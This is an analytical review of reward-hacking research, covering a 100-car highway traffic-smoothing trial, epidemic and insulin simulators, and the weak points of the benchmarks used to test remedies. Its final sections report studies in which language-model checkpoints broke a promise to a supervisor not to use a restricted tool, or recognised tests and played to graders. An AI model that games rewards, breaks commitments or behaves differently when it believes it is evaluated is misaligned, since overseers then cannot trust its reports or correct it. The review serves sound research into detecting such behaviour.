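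### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest road test came from a consortium that includes developers of Flow, the traffic software in the reward-hacking experiments. In November 2022, it put 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves and save fuel, as Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*. A central server sent each car a target speed, and a controller in the car decided how to follow it. The controllers the team developed included learned policies, explicit formulas and *model predictive control*, which plans ahead with a model of the traffic. More than 150 trained drivers took part, and the cars ran in the morning rush hour for five days, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023).

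Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, give the history of the learned controller. They did not train it in SUMO, which needs long calibration and runs slowly. They built a simulator with a single lane, in which the first car replays a speed recording from the real highway and the cars behind it follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The reward went through five versions:

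| Version | Main change to the reward | Behaviour in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Penalises the car's own fuel use and harsh acceleration | Cars crashed to avoid further penalties and opened large gaps |
| 2 | Adds a point for every step and a penalty for gaps outside set limits | Crashes and large gaps continued, and most controllers made fuel economy worse |
| 3 | Also counts the fuel used by the 24 cars behind | Crashing and stopping ended, but cars kept the largest gap allowed |
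| 4 | Adds a small penalty on the gap | Gaps became reasonable |
| 5, used on the road | Penalises departures from the target speed | Gaps stayed reasonable |

This is good evidence that engineers write faulty rewards even when they are trying not to. In the first version, crashing ended the penalties early, a problem Fox and colleagues also noticed in their insulin reward. Counting only the car's own fuel made the reward too narrow, and the gap appeared because the reward didn't penalize it. Jang and colleagues also write that the "degenerate" way to save the most energy is to stop, much as Pan and colleagues' agent did on the ramp. The team changed what the controller observed as well as its reward, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the new rewards.

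The final reward for one step was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − c₃F − c₄G

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed and v* the target speed from the server. F is the average fuel use of the car and those behind it, and G is 1 if the gap is outside its limits and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ are weights.

The team had other safeguards besides this reward. The controller could only change the speed and gap settings of the car's adaptive cruise control, which kept its normal safety functions. The team also checked speed separately from fuel economy. In a simulation of free-flowing traffic, one controller raised fuel economy from 36.9 to 49.2 miles per gallon but slowed the traffic from 72 to 52 miles per hour. The team used that controller only below 60 miles per hour and switched to another above that speed.

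The team measured the effects on a stretch of about four miles where roadside cameras record the path of every vehicle. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley team's own account, reports energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. The simulations gave similar results. In one with a stop-and-go wave, the final controller raised fuel economy from 37.9 to 46.0 miles per gallon, a fuel saving of about 18%. But several kinds of controller ran during the week, so the learned one may not account for all of the savings on the road.

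*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes another learned policy, later deployed on the same highway to set variable speed limits. The paper uses the camera data to study how well the system warns drivers of slower traffic ahead.

### An epidemic fitted to one number

The epidemic simulator has had much less testing. Kompella and colleagues fitted one parameter to real data, which sets how easily an infected person passes on the virus on average. They tried values from 0.01 to 0.03 and kept 0.03, which made deaths peak after about 30 days, as they had in Sweden. Because 0.03 was the highest value they tried, a higher one might have fitted at least as well. The date of the peak is also weak evidence of how much masks or school closures reduce infections, which a lockdown policy depends on.

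Kompella and colleagues chose Sweden because it had the fewest restrictions, so they considered the spread there the most "natural". Yet when they simulate Swedish policy elsewhere in the paper, they cut contacts by 70%. If they fitted the parameter without that cut, its value is too low, because it partly reflects the Swedish public's caution.

People in the epidemic simulator do not become cautious on their own. Without restrictions, they keep to their usual routine even when they are ill or the hospital is full. In early 2020, many people stayed at home before their governments told them to. Leaving out this behaviour exaggerates how bad an epidemic gets without rules. It also overstates the effect of a lockdown, because people would have taken some of the same precautions anyway. The fixed 99% compliance also overstates the effect of a lockdown if people tire of rules over time.

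The simulator also assumes that infections enter the town only at the start of a run. This favours early lockdowns in particular, because a town that eliminates the virus cannot be reinfected. New cases would reach a real town from outside, so a short early lockdown might only postpone its epidemic.

Kompella and colleagues found that their trained policy also worked well in a simulated town of 10,000 people, but that town shares all of these assumptions. They write that they calibrated the simulator mainly to show that calibration is possible, and that real use would require fitting it to local data with local experts. No real community had adopted their policies in 2020, and no government is known to have let a policy of this kind set its restrictions since then.

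### A faulty reward or a faulty simulator?

When a policy disappoints in the real world, the reward or the simulator may be at fault. Suppose R is the true reward and R′ the proxy, in the same units, while P stands for how the real world responds to actions and P′ for how the simulator responds. The gap between the return that a policy π promises in training and the return it really delivers then has two parts:

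J(π, R′, P′) − J(π, R, P) = [ J(π, R′, P′) − J(π, R, P′) ] + [ J(π, R, P′) − J(π, R, P) ]

The first bracket is the error of the reward, measured inside the simulator, and the second is the error of the simulator, measured with the true reward. The reward-hacking experiments treat the simulator as the world, so the second bracket is zero by design. That makes the effect of a bad reward easy to measure, but the experiments provide no information about simulator error. Laidlaw and colleagues note that research on robust reinforcement learning has instead mostly focused on wrong models of how the world responds.

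A single exploit can depend on both a simulator bug and a misspecified reward. In Riverraid, a bug halts the plane at the start of the level while the game's clock keeps running, so the plane collects its reward for survival without meeting an enemy. Correcting either error would remove the exploit. If the programmers fixed the bug, the plane would have to fly on, and if they rewarded the game score instead of survival, a halted plane would earn nothing.

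The same test, correcting one thing at a time, helps to sort the other cases:

| Exploit | With a correct reward | With a more realistic simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plane halts in Riverraid | Halting earns nothing | Halting is impossible |
| Car parks on the ramp | The car merges | Parking may still raise average speed, until somebody moves the car |
| Glucose stays near 590 | The agent gives more insulin | The patient may die, which the cost reward penalises heavily |
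| Lockdown before visible illness | The government waits | Early action probably achieves less, but may still score well |

The glucose failure comes partly from the simulator as well as the reward. A person with type 1 diabetes and so little insulin would develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The simulator models glucose and insulin but not these acids, so its patient survives. If it modelled ketoacidosis, the penalty for death would push the agent to give more insulin, but only enough to keep the patient alive.

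The boundary blurs when a model of the world also computes the reward. Jang and colleagues found that a realistic model of one car's engine has jumps in fuel use where the gears shift, and that an optimiser can exploit them by driving at an uneven speed. The model may be right about that car, but the behaviour is undesirable on a road full of different cars. The team replaced the model with a smoother one that averages over many vehicles, in which steady driving is best.

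### Which findings carry over to the real world?

A policy that looks safe in an inaccurate simulator may be unsafe outside it, even if the reward is perfect. Training makes this worse because it selects policies that score higher in the simulator than they would in reality. Suppose 100 policies are equally good in reality, and the simulator's estimate of each one's return is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The policy with the highest estimate will seem about 25 points better than it is. For insulin, that policy might keep glucose just above the danger line, which works well for a simulated patient who never exercises but could harm a real patient who does. Kwon and colleagues' policies failed in a similar way when tested on simulated patients with different bodies.

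An exploit found in an inaccurate simulator can still be a useful warning, because the reward formula does not depend on the simulator. On a real road too, blocking a ramp would raise the average speed if the highway sped up enough. The simulator's accuracy matters only for judging whether an agent could cause this, and many real roads have the slow merging and lightly used ramps that make it possible.

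Even an exploit that depends on a bug can point to a real weakness in the reward, which a designer who only fixed the bug would miss. No aircraft can halt in mid-air as the one in Riverraid did, but a real drone rewarded for staying aloft without using its equipment could circle above its base all day. On Interstate 24, the engineers changed the reward because of the simulated crashes and huge gaps, before the final controller drove on the highway.

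Missing a real exploit can do much more harm than a false alarm from a simulator, which wastes some engineering time. Finding no exploit is also much weaker evidence than finding one, because the simulator may lack the feature a policy would exploit. For example, an insulin policy can't learn to exploit a patient's exercise, or do harm through it, in a simulator where nobody exercises.

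## What do scores in these test beds measure?

A score in these test beds measures how well a policy satisfies a formula the experimenters chose. Researchers adjust the training so that one known fault does damage, and a remedy scores well if it limits that damage. The scores are useful for comparing remedies on those faults, but they are a poor guide to how common reward hacking is. They also have no bearing on a problem that researchers now find in language models, which can reason about what their graders will reward.

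### One true reward among many

To score a policy automatically, experimenters need a true reward that a program can compute, so they have to choose its terms and weights. Different terms or weights can change whether the same behaviour is judged good or bad.

The COVID-19 reward gives political cost a weight of 10. If its designers had chosen 1, tightening the rules when nobody is ill would be as bad as 10 days at the strictest stage instead of 100. An agent trained on the proxy would still learn the same policy, because the proxy leaves out political cost. By the estimate given earlier, political cost accounts for about 27 of the 29.57 points that Laidlaw and colleagues' agent lost, so with a weight of 1 the agent would lose at most about 5.3 points.

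The reference policy lost 12.26 points with the original weight. Unless political cost made up more than about 63% of that loss, the agent would beat the reference policy with the new weight, and its behaviour would no longer count as reward hacking. In the glucose setting, researchers have already swapped the true reward and the proxy.

### Three faults of the same kind

Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards, but later work mostly uses only one for each of the three simulators: average speed in place of commute time for traffic, a reward without political cost for COVID-19, and treatment cost in place of health for glucose. All three are ontological misspecifications. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes its test environments as also covering misweighting and errors of scope, but the proxies it lists for these simulators include neither.

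Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the simulator configurations of the earlier papers, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in score to the remedy. But if every group develops its methods on the same three faults, the methods that look best may simply happen to suit those faults.

In the traffic and glucose test beds, the exploit leads the agent into situations the reference policy almost never reaches, such as a permanent stop on a ramp or a glucose level near 590. A penalty for unfamiliar situations is well suited to these faults. It would do much less to deter an agent from holding each ramp car for a minute, since short waits also occur in ordinary traffic.

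Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested their repair method on a second proxy in the traffic and COVID-19 settings, and it worked there too. This is some evidence that the method isn't limited to the usual faults. However, they chose the extra proxies themselves, knowing how their method worked.

### Why researchers tuned the agents to misbehave

Laidlaw and colleagues write that they adjusted the training settings, including the learning rate, batch size and number of training rounds, mainly to make sure that agents optimised the proxy properly and that hacking occurred when they applied no remedy. This was reasonable because they wanted to know whether their remedies prevent hacking, and they couldn't test that on an agent that would never find the exploit anyway.

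These studies don't estimate how often proxy rewards do harm. The proxy did harm in all three of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulators because they selected and tuned for harm. Five of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies were harmful, but they wrote the proxies to study misspecification. Anthropic gives a similar warning about failure rates in its own tests of language models, because it deliberately searched for interesting failures.

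Tuning also affects how bad the failures look. The traffic agent's score of −57,380 depends on how much it was trained. With less training, it might have blocked the ramp in fewer runs or not at all.

When test beds contain only harmful proxies, researchers also can't measure how much a remedy hurts performance when the proxy is fine. With a good proxy, for example, a penalty that keeps an agent close to a mediocre reference policy only prevents improvement. Measuring this effect would require bringing back some of the harmless proxies, such as the one that penalises acceleration too little.

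### What a few training runs can hide

Laidlaw and colleagues trained each version of an agent five times and reported the median. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used three runs for their main results. Both groups probably used so few runs because training takes a lot of computation. Laidlaw and colleagues tested six kinds of penalty for departing from the reference policy, each at a range of strengths, so one more run of each version would have added dozens of runs per simulator.

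A remedy that fails in a fifth of all runs has a 51% chance of showing no failure in three runs and a 33% chance in five. Even when a failure occurs, the median can hide it. With one of the penalties on unusual states, Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic agents had a median true reward of −1,340, better than the reference policy's −2,280, but the standard deviation was 22,600. If four of the five runs were near the median, the fifth must have scored between −50,000 and −60,000, about as badly as an agent with no penalty. The penalty probably failed completely in one run, or possibly two.

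For their significance tests, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues averaged the middle five of nine runs. This makes comparisons between methods less sensitive to luck, but a method that failed disastrously in two runs could get the same score as one that never failed. That difference would matter a great deal to someone choosing an insulin controller.

The ranking of methods may also depend on how much data the agents train on. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) found that the ranking of reinforcement learning algorithms can change with the amount of data, and that standard evaluation methods had led a line of research to incorrect conclusions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used shorter training and smaller batches than Laidlaw and colleagues, so their ranking of the remedies might not hold for longer training.

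### Reference policies copied from sensible controllers

Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks to copy existing driving, insulin and lockdown policies and used the copies as reference policies, because designers often obtain reference policies by imitation. Their agents start training as copies of the reference policy, which speeds up learning and is common practice with language models.

These choices are realistic for roads and insulin pumps, where decent controllers already exist, but they make the problem easier than it would be in a new field. A sensible reference policy provides an example of acceptable behaviour that a remedy can use. In the tomato garden, Laidlaw and colleagues even trained the reference policy on the true reward, which a designer with a faulty reward could not do, and then made a tenth of its actions random to leave room for improvement.

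The rescaled scores also depend on the reference policy, which is assigned a score of 0. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' reference policies for traffic and glucose learned from only a few demonstrations, so a score of 0.5 in their paper may not mean the same as a 0.5 calculated from Laidlaw and colleagues' results.

### Judges who never miss a parked car

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated all their preferences from the true reward. They say they did this because it is standard practice in the field and because paying experts for so many comparisons would be too expensive.

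They also explain why their simulated judges compare whole runs, even though short clips would make it easier to learn which action was at fault. They cite a 2022 study by Knox and others, which found that people judge a clip less by its total reward than by how far the actions fell short of the best ones available. For example, a driver who slows down to let someone merge collects little reward for speed during the clip, but a person may still approve. Simulating such a judge requires knowing the best action at every moment, which takes a great deal of computation in these simulators. They argue that the total reward is a more faithful substitute when the judge compares whole runs.

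Even so, these simulated judges are probably far too accurate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge picks the better of two runs 99.995% of the time if their totals differ by 10 points. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic experiments, even two well-behaved policies differed by more than 1,000 points. Unless Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scaled the totals down first, their judges would hardly ever make a mistake in traffic. They tested noisier judges only in the garden, where totals are much smaller (between 2 and 9 points for Laidlaw and colleagues' policies).

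Real people also make mistakes that extra comparisons don't correct. If each judge is right 90% of the time and errs independently, a majority of five is right 99% of the time. But if all five watch the highway and overlook the ramp, they will prefer the policy that blocks it, and a method trained on their choices will learn to block the ramp.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) also use a language model as the judge, but they still use no human judges. They acknowledge that the Bradley-Terry model is a flawed account of human judgement.

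### Ageing code and inherited settings

The traffic software dates from 2017 and the epidemic simulator from 2020. Laidlaw and colleagues built their training code on both, using the general-purpose libraries RLlib and PyTorch, and kept some traffic settings that Pan and colleagues had tuned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reused the configurations from both papers. Reuse saves work, but a mistake in an early version can carry over unnoticed into every later result.

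The formula for the COVID-19 benchmark is not entirely settled. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives the term for changes of stage a weight of 0.01, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report 0.02. The difference hardly affects the scores, and the two papers may define the term differently.

Other details of the code matter more. Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy, a penalty on states that are unusual under the reference policy, relies on an extra network to estimate how unusual a state is. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* found that the original code trained this network too little. With more training, the remedy did better in the worst case, and its agents spent less time in situations the reference policy never visits. A new method can therefore outperform an old one partly because its supporting network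 was trained more carefully, so the paper sensibly includes the improved version in its comparisons. All these groups have published their code, so others can check such details.

### What carries over to language models?

Laidlaw and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model that answers prompts. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter network trained on preference data to score answers. For the true reward, they used a scoring network with 8 billion parameters, because larger networks are harder to exploit. The two penalties in the table discourage answers that the original model would rarely give. The usual one, the KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, grows with the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original. The chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself, so it rises much faster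 as an answer becomes less likely under the original model.

| Policy | Median true reward |
| --- | --- |
| Original language model (reference policy) | 16.37 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | 9.16 |
| Trained on the proxy, KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Trained on the proxy, chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

The proxy correlated with the true reward on the original model's answers, but the correlation broke down when training pushed the model towards unusual ones. The same breakdown occurred in the simulators with very different agents, which is good evidence that it is a general risk of optimising a proxy.

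The true reward is even more questionable here than in the simulators. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a model directly on it because they found that a model could hack it too. They also had another language model, GPT-4o mini, compare the trained models' answers with the original model's. The median win rate was 52.8% with the chi-squared penalty and 51.5% with KL, so the improvements were slight. One of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of its comparisons, a failure that the median true reward in the table does not show.

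The experiment also doesn't test one of the main lessons from the glucose simulator, that small changes to many actions can add up to a dangerous state. Laidlaw and colleagues treat each answer as a single action, so changes can't accumulate. They expect the lesson to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, both of which are now routine.

A language model may also work out what a grader rewards and act accordingly, because it was trained on text about graders and tests. The simulator agents cannot do this. The traffic agent observes only the positions and speeds of cars, so it has no information about its designers or how they compute its reward. It parks on the ramp only because parking earned a high score in training.

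In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* and measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model on synthetic articles, papers and textbook passages. One copy is taught that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other is taught the reverse. If the copies then behave differently on the same tasks, in the direction of what each was taught the grader rewards, the model is seeking reward. The researchers train these beliefs into the model rather than stating them in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

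In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints (saved versions) from the training of OpenAI's o3 model, and found that the copies broke the promise this often:

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
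| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on the behavior it predicted the grader would reward. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The effect may not occur in all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it.

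Reward-seeking is not the same as reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult programming tests to be skipped. This can be a narrow habit that involves no thought about reward, and the parked car is the same kind of habit.

A traffic policy that blocks the ramp will do so whether or not anyone is watching, so running it in the simulator is a fair test. But a reward-seeking language model may behave well in a test because it expects the test to reward good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised even their set-up as a test, and one chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that. Correcting the reward is also less reassuring for such a model, because further training may change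 only its beliefs about what earns reward.

Reward-seeking has little chance to develop in the simulator agents, even if their networks were capable of it, because each agent learns one task with one reward and a habit that suits the task is enough. If a model instead trains on 100 different tasks, a trick that works on one of them earns reward in 1% of its training, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of it. *Physics of RL*, a post about a simple mathematical model, proposes on similar grounds that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking prevail even if it is very rare at the start.

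Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test quantitatively arguments such as the claim that diverse training favours reward-seeking. Testing that claim requires many tasks and a model that can represent its grader, and the epidemic, traffic and glucose simulators provide neither.

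### What would a better test contain?

A better test would use a proxy reward that omits several harms. If it omits only one, a method can succeed by correcting a single mistake, but a real designer may have overlooked several. In a traffic test, the proxy could ignore long waits on the ramp, unequal delays between drivers and harsh braking. The test could also include some harmless proxies to show whether a remedy blocks improvements.

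A stronger evaluation would score each policy under several versions of the true reward that reasonable people might choose, and report the scores separately. For COVID-19, these versions could put different weights on political cost. A remedy that does well under all of them is more convincing than one that does well only when the weight is exactly 10.

For traffic and COVID-19, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* scores each finished policy on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several levels of correlation with the proxy. The paper's main method had the highest average score and the smallest spread over a wide range of these levels. But the random rewards only change the weights on the same few features, so they can't penalise a harm that the benchmark's designers forgot. The test also favours the paper's method, which trains against the worst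 reward with a given correlation.

The paper's separate worst-case scores exclude runs that enter situations the reference policy never visits, because the worst possible reward there has no lower limit. The paper also reports how much time policies spend in those situations. Reward hacking is most likely there, so readers need to look at both the scores and the time figure.

Real people should judge at least some of the runs. With 300 comparisons, which would take about five hours at a minute each, researchers could estimate to within about six percentage points how often people agree with the true reward. The sample should include runs with known exploits, to check whether people notice them.

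Finally, the people who develop a remedy should not know the faults in advance. One group could write the faulty rewards and keep them secret until others have submitted their methods. The organisers would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a remedy that fails in one run out of 20.

Højmark and colleagues similarly checked their measure on two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to hack rewards. For one, a version of gpt-oss-120b, the gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's view of how thoroughly each had learned to hack. Højmark and colleagues knew that both models were reward hackers, so the test was not fully blind, but they had not created the behaviour they were trying to measure.

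Some newer benchmarks for language models have other parts of this design. SpecBench hides its complete tests from the agents, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants exploits that a program can detect with certainty. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trains language models on four games with different loopholes, one of which involves a proxy metric, and finds that models often learn to exploit them without being told to. These loopholes are more varied than the three substitutions in the simulators. In all these benchmarks, the designers still decide what counts as cheating, so the benchmarks don't test what happens when people disagree about the goal.
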